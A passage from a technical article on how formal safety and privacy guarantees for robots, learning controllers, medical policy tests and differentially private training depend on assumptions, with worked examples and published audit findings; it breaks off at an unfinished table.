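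The filter was also tested on a real arm, which moved a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way. In the trials shown, h stayed above zero throughout. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter calculates h from its own map of the surroundings. An obstacle missing from the map would not lower h, even if the arm hit it.

### Sensor error

A shield with a perfect model of how a car brakes can still rely on a wrong measurement of the car's position. In the braking example, suppose the brakes do provide 8 m/s², but the sensor reports 25 metres to the obstacle when the true distance is 22. The car then hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 22), or about 7 m/s.

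Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, showed the effect of state estimation error on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. With a standard safety filter, the robot collided with an obstacle as its estimate of its own position drifted. The researchers designed two new filters to handle such errors. One has a formal certificate that it can check after choosing each command. The other is faster and uses a neural network that learns how much caution to add, but it has no formal guarantee. The robot used the faster filter and got through the obstacle field despite the errors.

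*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar test with a tracked robot on a raised concrete platform, where the robot could fall if it crossed a marked boundary. A filter with no allowance for sensor error broke the safety condition. So did one whose allowance depended on the robot's distance from danger but did not grow when the robot's position estimate became less certain.

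### From simulator to hardware

Developers often get their models of the environment from simulators, so it matters whether a system that is safe in simulation is also safe on a real machine. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on this question with three neural networks that control robot arms. Each network ran 30 times under each of four conditions, both in a simulator and in matching scenes on a real arm, for a total of 360 simulated runs and 360 physical ones.

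Networks that completed more tasks in simulation also completed more on the real arm, with a correlation of 0.91. Their rates of safety violations in the two settings were almost uncorrelated (0.09). The same kinds of accident occurred in both, though. One network, for example, knocked over an object before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the real arm.

Some of the mismatch could be chance. With 30 runs and a true violation rate of 20%, the measured rate varies with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The networks had no shield, so the experiment doesn't test a guarantee. But a probabilistic shield needs numerical estimates of risk, and these results suggest that a simulator can be much better at showing what goes wrong than at predicting how often it happens.

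### Why a proof about a network doesn't cover the aircraft

An alternative is to leave out the environment and prove properties of the neural network alone. Researchers did this for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Such a proof has the form

for every input x in a set X, the network's output N(x) is acceptable

while safety in flight depends on a sequence:

next state = f(state, N(state))

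Here f is the physics of the two aircraft, which the first statement leaves out. A network could satisfy the property by alternating between left and right commands every second while an intruder is straight ahead, but the aircraft would fly almost straight on. To prove safety in flight, engineers need a set of safe states that the system never leaves, as in a shield's proof.

Bak and Tran constructed their collisions as counterexamples, and their analysis included the physics of the aircraft's motion. They divided all possible near-collisions, in which the aircraft pass within about 150 metres of each other at the same height, into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, a program stepped back one second at a time and kept only the earlier states from which the networks would have given the necessary command. If it reached a point where the aircraft were more than 18.5 km apart, outside the system's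 range, it had found a possible route to a collision. The program rounded the networks' inputs to simplify the problem, so Bak and Tran checked each route by replaying it with the original networks.

Bak and Tran usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The numerical value of the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180° at that moment, which they suspect caused the switch.

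Random testing could easily have missed many of these cases. Batches of 1.5 million random encounters at a constant height difference had an average of 17 near-collisions each. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one near-collision in every 14 batches.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft itself flies at 305 to 366 m/s, but only for the version with rounded inputs. At 294 m/s, just below that range, they found a collision when using the original networks.

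The idealised model assumes that the intruder never turns. A collision under this assumption still refutes any claim that the system is safe in general, because a general claim has to cover the easy cases too. The proof of safety at high speed, however, might not hold once the intruder turns.

### Shields that cover a set of models

Researchers who work on robust methods reply that a proof doesn't need the exact model. It can cover every model in a set. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each transition probability with an interval. Their shield uses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

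β(s) = min over actions a, max over P in the set, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × β(s′)

β(s) is an upper limit on the risk of ever breaking the safety rule from state s, if the system acts as safely as possible. The shield also gives the system a risk budget and updates it after every step, so risks can't add up unnoticed as they did in the drone example. If the true probabilities lie in the set, the total risk stays within the budget.

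The intervals come from repeated trials of each action. Suppose an action has never caused a crash in n trials. A shield that uses the observed frequency treats the risk as zero. The standard interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use has an upper end of

1 − (τ/2)^(1/n)

where τ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the truth. A model with 1,000 unknown probabilities needs 1,000 intervals. To be 95% confident that all of them are right, the researchers' method divides the 5% among them, which makes each one wider:

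| Trials without a crash | Highest risk, one interval | Highest risk, 1,000 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 65% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.05% |

With a total risk budget of 5% and 100 trials, the shield would have to block this action in the larger model even if the action were perfectly safe. With 1,000 trials, the shield could permit it about four times.

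In simulated games and a data-streaming task, the robust shields met their safety thresholds, while shields based on observed frequencies often missed theirs with small or moderate samples. The robust shields earned less reward with little data, but their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true model as the samples grew. In one version of the game Pacman, the smallest samples gave such wide intervals that no shield could meet the threshold. The safety tests used only 15 episodes for each of three random starting points, so they could have missed small violations.

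The loss of reward comes from ignorance of the model, not from shielding itself. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would make eventual failure possible, costs nothing in the long run compared with the best policy that is always safe. The braking example shows how the cost grows with the set:

| Weakest braking in the set | Distance the shield keeps at 20 m/s | Top speed with 25 m of clear road |
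|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 20 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 17 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | 10 m/s |

A shield that assumes a car can brake at only 2 m/s² limits it, with 25 metres of clear road ahead, to half the speed that would be safe on days when its brakes achieve 8 m/s².

Allowing for sensor error has a similar drawback. On the raised platform, a filter with a large fixed allowance braked earlier and followed its path less closely. Some filters accept a command only if it is safe for every position the robot might be in. Rober and colleagues point out that these filters struggle when the robot could be on either side of an obstacle's centre line, because it should steer left from some of the possible positions and right from others. Other designs give up part of the guarantee instead. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that when a robot's motors don't follow commands exactly,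 one type of filter guarantees only that the robot stays within an enlarged set of states, including some outside the original safe set. Another type keeps the robot within the original set, but only while the error stays below a fixed limit.

The robust guarantee assumes that the true environment lies within a set of models, instead of assuming that a single model is correct. This is easier to satisfy, and statistics can support it, though not with certainty. If all the intervals contain the true values with 95% confidence and the risk budget is 1%, the guarantee still allows a total risk of almost 6%, because a misleading sample could produce intervals that miss the true values and leave the system unprotected.

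Trials also can't prove that an event is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that they know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

The trials must also come from the environment where the system will work. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues met this condition because they sampled from the same simulator in which they tested their shields. A carmaker that measures braking only on dry roads will get a narrow interval around 8 m/s². More dry-road tests will narrow the interval further, but it won't include the 6 m/s² of a wet road. The carmaker can widen the interval by judgement and accept slower driving on dry days. It can also let the car update the interval as it drives, for example with a statistical method called a Gaussian process, or monitor the brakes and abandon the model when the measurements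 contradict it.

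## Smoothness, noise and clean data when a system learns safely from experience

Sometimes engineers have no model of the environment, so a system has to learn what is safe by trying things. Suppose an engineer is tuning a drone's controller. Each test flight gives one setting a score, and a negative score means the drone could crash. The engineer wants the best setting but must never test an unsafe one.

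SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses a Gaussian process for this. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a few noisy measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

1. It starts from a setting that the engineer knows is safe.
2. From the scores so far, it calculates an estimated score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x.
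3. It draws a confidence band from μ(x) − β × σ(x) to μ(x) + β × σ(x).
4. It treats a setting as safe only if the bottom of the band is above the safety threshold. The original version also uses a limit on how steeply the score can change.
5. Among the safe settings that could be the best, or could reveal more safe settings, it tests the one with the widest band. Then it returns to step 2.

If the true scores lie inside the band at every setting, every test is safe. The guarantee therefore depends on β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a formula that makes the band wide enough with a chosen probability:

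β = B + a term for measurement noise

B is an assumed upper limit on the function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, which measures how large the function is and how sharply it bends. The norm depends on a kernel, a formula for how similar the scores of nearby settings should be, and on the kernel's length scale, roughly the distance over which scores stay similar. With the most common kernel, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over a long distance can have a norm of about 1.4, but one that falls just as far within a fifth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10.

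Suppose the estimate at some setting is 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and there is no noise, so β equals B. If the engineer assumes a norm of at most 2.5, the bottom of the band is 1.5 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the drone flies. If the true norm is 10, the band should have reached down to 1.5 − 10 × 0.5 = −3.5, and the drone could crash.

### When β is a guess

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt used a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4, instead of a valid formula. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most practical applications still fix β at a constant, which often invalidates the guarantee but can produce usefully cautious behaviour.

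Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect in controlled experiments with 100 artificial functions, each with a norm of 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 tests in each run. The formula permitted a failure rate of 1%.

| Safety rule | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
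| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 77% |
| Slope limit (LoSBO) | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 91% |

Final performance is how far the algorithm moved from the safety threshold towards the best possible score. The last row shows results for a different method, described below.

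With B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below 1%, but the theorem guarantees at most 1% for each function separately. An engineer has only one drone, and its function might be the one with the 13% failure rate.

The engineer could find a better β by trial and error, but the failed trials would be the crashes that SafeOpt is supposed to prevent. A very high B is safe, but it can make the band so wide that the algorithm never finds a second setting to test. The engineer also has no good way to judge what counts as high. Mathematicians understand the norm well, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently derive a limit on the norm from what engineers typically know.

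The kernel can be wrong too. Fiedler and colleagues also found unsafe runs when they gave the algorithm the correct norm but a length scale four times too long. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* cites a 2019 application by Wischnewski and colleagues in which wrong Gaussian process settings caused safety violations.

### A limit on slope and noise

Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with two quantities that engineers can interpret. One is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score can change between settings. The other is a limit E on the measurement error. If a test gives a score y, their algorithm, LoSBO, treats a setting at distance d as safe when

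y − E − L × d ≥ safety threshold

As in the Lipschitz check for robustness certificates, the score can fall by at most L × d over that distance, and E allows for noise in y. For example, if y is 10, E is 1, L is 2 and the threshold is 5, the algorithm can test settings up to two units away. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe settings to test, but a bad choice of β can't make a test unsafe.

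LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the experiments and also performed best. But the researchers calculated L from the true functions, which nobody can do for a real drone, and then added 10%. If the true L in the example were 4 instead of 2, the score two units away could be as low as 9 − 8 = 1, well below the threshold. Measuring the slope in advance requires tests, which must also be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* suggests using a simulator or a sensitivity analysis, but then the guarantee depends on the simulator.

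Steep slopes are also most likely where they do the most harm, near the point where a system becomes unstable. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a constant a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to almost nothing if a is 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if a is 1.0001. An engineer who had tested only stable settings could badly underestimate how suddenly the system becomes unstable.

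The noise limit can also fail. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, they have no maximum. If the engineer sets E at three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 100 measurements is too high by more than E is about 13%. Most such errors would do no harm, because they are dangerous only when the slope is also near its limit, but the guarantee is no longer absolute.

### Estimating the norm from data

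Another approach is to let the algorithm estimate the norm as it collects data. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a finite set of measurements generally gives only a lower limit on the norm. The algorithm can calculate the norm of the smoothest curve through the data, but the true function could dip sharply between two measurements and so have a larger norm.

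Tokmak and colleagues choose B by generating 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculating the norm of each, and taking a value near the top of the list. With their settings, they are 99% confident that B is high enough with probability at least 90%. In tests on 200 artificial functions, B was too low for only two. On another function, with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe tests when given a B of 1 and missed the best setting when given a B of 25. The new method found the best setting without making unsafe tests. It also tuned a controller for a real pendulum over 30 rounds without an unsafe test.

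The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from. The test with 200 functions can't show whether the assumption is reasonable, because those functions were also random sums of kernels, much like the ones used to obtain B. The pendulum is better evidence, but it is only one system.

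Wenzel and colleagues take measurements on finer and finer grids, track how the norm of the smoothest fitting curve rises, and extrapolate to its final value. Their method uses no random functions, but it requires the function being measured to be somewhat smoother than membership in the kernel's function space already implies, and the measurements to be safe and free of noise. Engineers can meet those conditions when they are approximating a controller they can already compute, but not when they are testing an unfamiliar drone.

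### Shields that learn their own model

The shields in the previous section start from a model or a set of models. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead learns how the system moves while it is running. Engineers supply a simple backup controller and a region where it can keep the system safe forever. Like the emergency-manoeuvre filter that Oh and colleagues tested, the shield permits an action only if the backup controller could safely take over afterwards. The predicted positions, with a margin for uncertainty, must stay safe and end inside the region.

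At the end of training, the shielded system had no safety violations in any of ten simulated tasks. Some violations occurred early in training, when the Gaussian process was still inaccurate. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process is already well calibrated, so it doesn't cover this early period.

The proof also assumes that the predicted positions follow a bell curve. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this and say that it broadly holds, although in one obstacle-avoidance task the predictions failed the tests at 13 of 21 time steps. The departures were small, and a test with 5,000 samples can detect differences that don't matter in practice. A more serious limitation is that the samples came from the fitted Gaussian process instead of the simulated system, so the tests couldn't show whether the process matched the system. Also, 5,000 samples reveal little about events with a probability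 of one in 100,000, the risk per step that the shield permits in most of the tasks.

A simulated hopping robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, but the shield overrode the learned controller at every step, so only the backup controller acted.

### Testing a new policy on old records

In medicine, trying out actions to see which are safe is often unacceptable, but hospitals have records of past treatment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Thomas and colleagues (2019) use the name Seldonian for algorithms that return a new result only if they are confident it meets a safety requirement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, describes three steps:

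1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the second part for a safety test. If the candidate fails, return "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a bad policy can pass by luck. If 20 bad candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

Old records show what happened under the old policy, so the test has to reweight them to evaluate a new policy. Suppose a hospital used to choose between drugs A and B by tossing a coin, and the new policy would give A to 90% of patients. Each record of drug A gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each record of drug B gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This method, called importance sampling, can't evaluate a treatment that the old policy never used.

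With results scored from 0 to 1, Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write a standard version of the test as

average weighted result − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≥ old policy's average result

Here n is the number of records, b is the largest possible weighted result, and δ is the permitted chance of releasing a worse policy. With n = 1,000, δ = 5% and b = 1.8, the margin is 7 percentage points. If the old policy cured 60% of patients, the new one passes only if its estimated cure rate is at least 67%.

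The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of results, but it assumes that the records are accurate. Ozisik and Thomas point out that one study of treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, used data generated from doctors' handwritten notes, which are likely to contain errors and missing entries.

They analysed how far false records can raise the left-hand side of the test. With ordinary importance sampling, k false records can raise it by up to

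i × (k/(n + k) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k)))

where i is the largest possible weight. One false record among 1,000 adds at most 0.2 percentage points when i is 1.8. But weights multiply when treatment involves several decisions. After ten choices between drugs A and B, the largest weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and one false record can add 36 points. In that case the test's own margin would be about 14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no policy could pass anyway.

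People therefore often use weighted importance sampling, which divides each weight by the sum of the weights and needs less data. This makes the results depend on each other, so the test's theorem no longer strictly applies. It can also give a single record great influence. Suppose the old ten-decision policy cures 55% of patients and the new one would cure only 50%. The weights of 1,000 genuine records add up to about 1,000 on average. A clerical error then adds a record of a patient who received drug A ten times and recovered. Its weight is 357, which is 26% of the new total. If the genuine records alone would give the correct estimate of 50%, the added record raises it to 63%. This version of the test subtracts a margin of only 3.9 points, which leaves 59%, so the worse policy passes.

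Ozisik and Thomas conclude that even one corrupted record can cause egregious violations of the guarantee. This is a worst-case analysis, much like a constructed counterexample. They propose capping the weights, which preserves the guarantee if the analyst knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. That is a weaker assumption than requiring every record to be clean. NeurIPS, which published the paper, added in its meta-review that a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace medical oversight.

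### Information missing from the records

A policy can also pass the test even when every record is accurate. Doctors often act on things they don't write down, such as how frail a patient looks. Statisticians call such a factor an unobserved confounder if it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same recorded symptoms. Half are frail, but the records don't show which. A drug lowers everyone's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The doctors suspect that it is hard on frail patients, so they give it mostly to the others:

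| Patients | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 450 | 360 (80%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Frail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 450 | 225 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 380 (76%) | 500 | 270 (54%) |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row might propose giving the drug to everyone. Half of all patients received it, so each of their records gets a weight of 2, and the estimated survival rate is 76%. The safety test subtracts a margin of 7.7 points, leaving 68.3%. This is above the 65% survival rate under the doctors' current practice, so the new policy passes. But the policy would actually lower survival to 60%, causing 50 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

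More records of the same kind would only shrink the margin of error around the wrong estimate. If the hospital had recorded frailty, the weights would have been 1/0.9 for sturdy patients who received the drug and 1/0.1 for frail patients who received it, and the estimate would have been the correct 60%.

Statisticians respond with sensitivity analysis, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. One common version assumes that the hidden information changed a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. In the example, the recorded odds are 1 to 1. If Γ is 2, a patient's true odds lay between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so the chance of receiving the drug was between one third and two thirds. Each treated patient then represents between 1.5 and 3 patients in the whole group, instead of exactly 2. In the worst case, each of the 120 treated patients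 who died represents 3 people, which gives 360 deaths per 1,000, or a survival rate of 64%.

| Largest effect of hidden information on the odds (Γ) | Lowest survival rate that fits the records |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 76% |
| 1.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 9 | 42% |

Even without the margin for chance, the new policy looks at least as good as current practice only if Γ is below about 1.9. In this example the true value is 9, because a sturdy patient's odds of getting the drug were 9 to 1. The analyst can't learn that value from the records. One rough guide is how much recorded factors such as age affect the odds, but the hidden factor could have a stronger effect than any of them.

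The analysis also becomes less informative when treatment involves many decisions. If hidden information could double the odds at each of ten decisions, one record might need 1,024 times as much weight as another with identical recorded data. The range of possible survival rates can then become too wide to support any conclusion.

Random assignment removes the problem, because a coin toss can't depend on how frail a patient looks. Software that chooses at random can also record the exact probability of each choice. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) mentions digital marketing as an early use of Seldonian methods, and a company can easily randomise which advertisement a customer sees. Doctors can randomise treatments in a clinical trial, but only when they have no good reason to think one is worse for the patient.

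## Differential privacy, where claimed guarantees are audited

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients and publishes the model. Anyone who can work out that a neighbour's record was in the training data has learned that the neighbour has HIV. Differential privacy sets a proved limit on how well anyone can do this, and researchers have developed a routine way to test whether a running program stays within the limit.

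Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person's record added. A program M that uses randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D′) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D) in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 0.1, adding one person's record can raise the probability of any result by about 11% at most. If ε is 1, it can multiply the probability by 2.7, and if ε is 8, by about 3,000. The δ allows a small exception, often one in 100,000.

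The simplest private programs add random noise to an answer. The sensitivity is the most that one extra record can change the answer, which is 1 for a count of patients. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with an average size of sensitivity/ε, or 10 patients if ε is 0.1.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) applies the same idea to training a neural network:

1. Put each record in a batch independently, with a small probability such as 1%.
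2. For each record in the batch, calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the model's numbers to reduce its error on that record.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, then add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ × C to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size, update the model and return to step 1.

Step 3 limits what one person can contribute, and the noise in step 4 hides a contribution of that size. The random sampling in step 1 adds protection because each record is missing from most batches and outsiders don't know which.

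### From the definition to an audit

An auditor trains the model many times, half the time with a particular record and half the time without it. A test then guesses from each trained model whether the record was there. Let T be the true-positive rate, the share of models trained with the record for which the test answers "yes". Let F be the false-positive rate, the share of "yes" answers for models trained without it. If S is the set of outputs for which the test answers "yes", the definition becomes

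T ≤ e^ε × F + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((T − δ) / F)

If the true-positive rate T is 0.5, the false-positive rate F is 0.01 and δ is close to zero, then ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9. This refutes a claimed ε of 1, which would allow a true-positive rate of at most 2.7% at the same false-positive rate.

The auditor has to estimate T and F from a limited number of models, so luck can distort the result. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. If the test returns "yes" only once and happens to be right, the measured F is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε. Auditors therefore replace T with a lower confidence limit and F with an upper one. In the example above, 200 models of each kind would show with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.5, and 10,000 would raise this bound to 3.7.

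### Gaps in the noise

Some violations are obvious from a single output. If one dataset can produce an output that a neighbouring dataset can't, anyone who sees that output can rule out the neighbour. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found that this could happen in all four general-purpose privacy systems then publicly available.

Mironov illustrates the problem with noise that is always an even number. An odd answer then means the true count is odd, however large the noise is. Floating-point arithmetic has a similar effect. The usual way of generating Laplace noise can't produce every number the computer can store, and the missing numbers fall in different places for a true count of 100 than for 101. With ε set to one in a million, an observer should learn almost nothing from one noisy answer. In practice, the observer could rule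 out one of the two counts almost 40% of the time.

Mironov used these gaps to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records from the PINQ system, with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε of less than one in a million. The attack was constructed, but it worked on real software. Rounding errors defeated the guarantee on ordinary queries, and adding more noise didn't help. In network verification, by contrast, rounding errors mostly matter only when an input is extremely close to a boundary. Mironov's repair rounds the noisy answer to a coarse grid, which removes the revealing final digits, and its proof covers floating-point arithmetic.

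### A published claim refuted

Tramèr and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21 and a δ of one in 100,000, which beat the previous best result by a factor of 30.

Tramèr and colleagues took one image of a digit, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern to make it distinctive. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. Their test flagged the image as present in 4,922 models from the first group and 174 from the second. With 174 false positives, the claimed guarantee would allow only about 216 true positives. After a very cautious allowance for sampling error, they concluded that ε was above 2.79. The test missed the image in 95% of the models trained with it, but it could still refute the claim because false positives were so rare.

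The cause was a bug. The program divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it, but calculated the noise as if the division came afterwards, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, though the correction makes the model considerably less accurate. The auditors say they could have refuted the claim with 1,000 models, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

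### Code that shuffles the data

The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes the independent sampling in step 1. This sampling produces batches of varying sizes, which are slow to process, so most programs shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches instead. Even so, developers often report the ε calculated for independent sampling, which *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) calls common practice.

When data is shuffled, each record appears exactly once in every pass. An attacker who knows what a batch without the target looks like can rule out those batches and narrow down where the target is. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated ε for one pass of 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and a δ of one in a million. ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Leaving the data in a fixed order gives almost the same value as shuffling.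 The permitted change in probability rises from a factor of 7 to about 59,000 when shuffling replaces independent sampling.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. In about two-thirds of them, the measured lower bound was substantially higher than the ε for independent sampling. These are some of the largest gaps:

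| Training data | Claimed ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These figures come from simulations of the noisy totals, with an attacker who controls every gradient. They refute the claimed ε for these settings but don't show that the published models leak this much to a realistic attacker. Annamalai and colleagues reply that differential privacy is supposed to hold against the strongest attacker, which is a fair standard for a claim people use to compare systems.

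They also trained real networks on pictures of clothing, with a claimed ε of 1 and batches of 100. An attacker who could insert the target's gradient and one gradient in each of the other batches showed that ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the same attack gave a lower bound of only 0.96.

If training doesn't sample data the way the privacy proof assumes, developers can change the sampling to match the proof or prove a guarantee for the method they actually use. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) provides such a proof for batches formed by random allocation.

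### Recent audits

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, looked inside the programs instead of only at their outputs. They ran each program on two datasets that differed by one record, with the same random numbers, and compared the values just before the program added noise. If these values differed by more than the declared sensitivity, the program had a bug.

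An audit of 12 open-source libraries reported 13 privacy violations. IBM's Diffprivlib calculated one sensitivity from only the lower limit of a feature's range. For a feature that runs from 0 to 100, the code would use 0² instead of 100² and add no noise to that value. The MOSTLY AI engine could spend its privacy budget twice but count it only once. The audit stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. It found no violations in the tested parts of several other libraries, including those from Google and OpenDP.

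Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found a problem in step 5. Many proofs cover only the noisy total, not its division by the batch size. Programs often divide by the expected batch size, which depends on the number of records, so adding a person makes the noise very slightly smaller. This change is almost undetectable in a single number, but an update contains one number for every parameter in the model. By a rough calculation, one update starts to distinguish 1,000 records from 1,001 when the model has about 500,000 parameters. For 60,000 records, the model would need about 1.8 billion parameters.

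Wang and colleagues audited four private training methods, three of which use Meta's Opacus library. All four leaked more information than the standard guarantee allows. The audits took so much computation that they covered only small datasets. The excess leakage disappears if developers divide by a fixed number that doesn't depend on the data.

A bug can also be visible only at some settings. *SnapAudit* (2025) tests private systems that give a language model confidential examples in its prompt. It describes a common mistake in which a programmer uses the variance of the noise where the program needs the standard deviation, so the intended value gets squared. A standard deviation of 2 becomes 4, which is safe but less accurate, while 0.5 becomes 0.25, which is too little noise. Auditors who test only strict privacy settings, where the noise is large, would miss the bug.

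Training thousands of models takes too much computation for large systems. One-run audits instead create many artificial records and include a random selection of them in a single training run. The auditor then guesses which were included. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves on earlier versions of this method, with lower bounds on ε that reach 63% to 84% of the proved value. Its audit also detects implementation errors that earlier one-run audits missed, but it assumes that the distribution of its test statistic approaches a bell curve.

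Evidence from systems in use is rarer. Apple has said since 2016 that differential privacy protects the usage data it collects from devices. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) examined the code on Apple's computers and concluded that the total privacy loss per device might have no limit. *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework* (Chourasia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports bugs and misconfigurations in Apple's software. According to *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026), several of these vulnerabilities come from the limited precision of computer numbers, which is also the basis of Mironov's attack. People were relying on this software, but the flaws alone don't show that anyone exploited them.

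### Why passing an audit proves little

An audit gives a lower bound on ε, and a proof gives an upper bound. If an audit shows that ε is at least 1 and the proof shows that it is at most 8, the true value could be anywhere in between. The proof's bound may be too high, or the auditor's test may be too weak.

Annamalai and colleagues' experiments show that a weak test can easily miss a violation. When their attacker could insert only the target's gradient, every measured ε was below the claimed one, even though the programs shuffled their data. Training too few models can also hide a violation. In an experiment on photographs with a claimed ε of 1, they found no violation with 1,000 trained models but found one with 10,000.

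Even a test that is always right can fail to refute a false privacy claim. Suppose a program publishes its training data, and so protects nobody. An auditor runs it 1,000 times with the target's record and 1,000 times without, and the test is right every time. The 95% confidence limits are still 99.6% for T and 0.37% for F, so the formula shows only that ε is at least 5.6. The audit therefore can't refute a claimed ε of 8.

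Rare failures are also easy to miss. A program that publishes a person's record once in every 10,000 runs breaks a guarantee with a δ of one in 100,000, but an auditor who runs it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. The auditor can't try every possible dataset either, and a bug may affect only a few of them.

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, studied auditors who can run a program but can't rely on knowing how it works. They proved that if such an auditor can efficiently verify a privacy guarantee, someone can also efficiently break it by finding two databases that can be told apart from the program's outputs. Verifying the strong guarantees that researchers usually want would take an infeasible number of runs.

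An upper bound therefore has to come from a proof, preferably one about the program that actually runs. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) presents an automatic method for proving differential privacy in programs that use floating-point arithmetic. Earlier tools of the same type either couldn't handle floating point or could only find counterexamples.

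## Which assumptions can be checked, before use and during it

A privacy audit can show that a claimed bound is false, but only a proof can show that it is true. The other assumptions behind a guarantee also differ in how much evidence can establish about them. They fall roughly into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Check | What the check leaves open |
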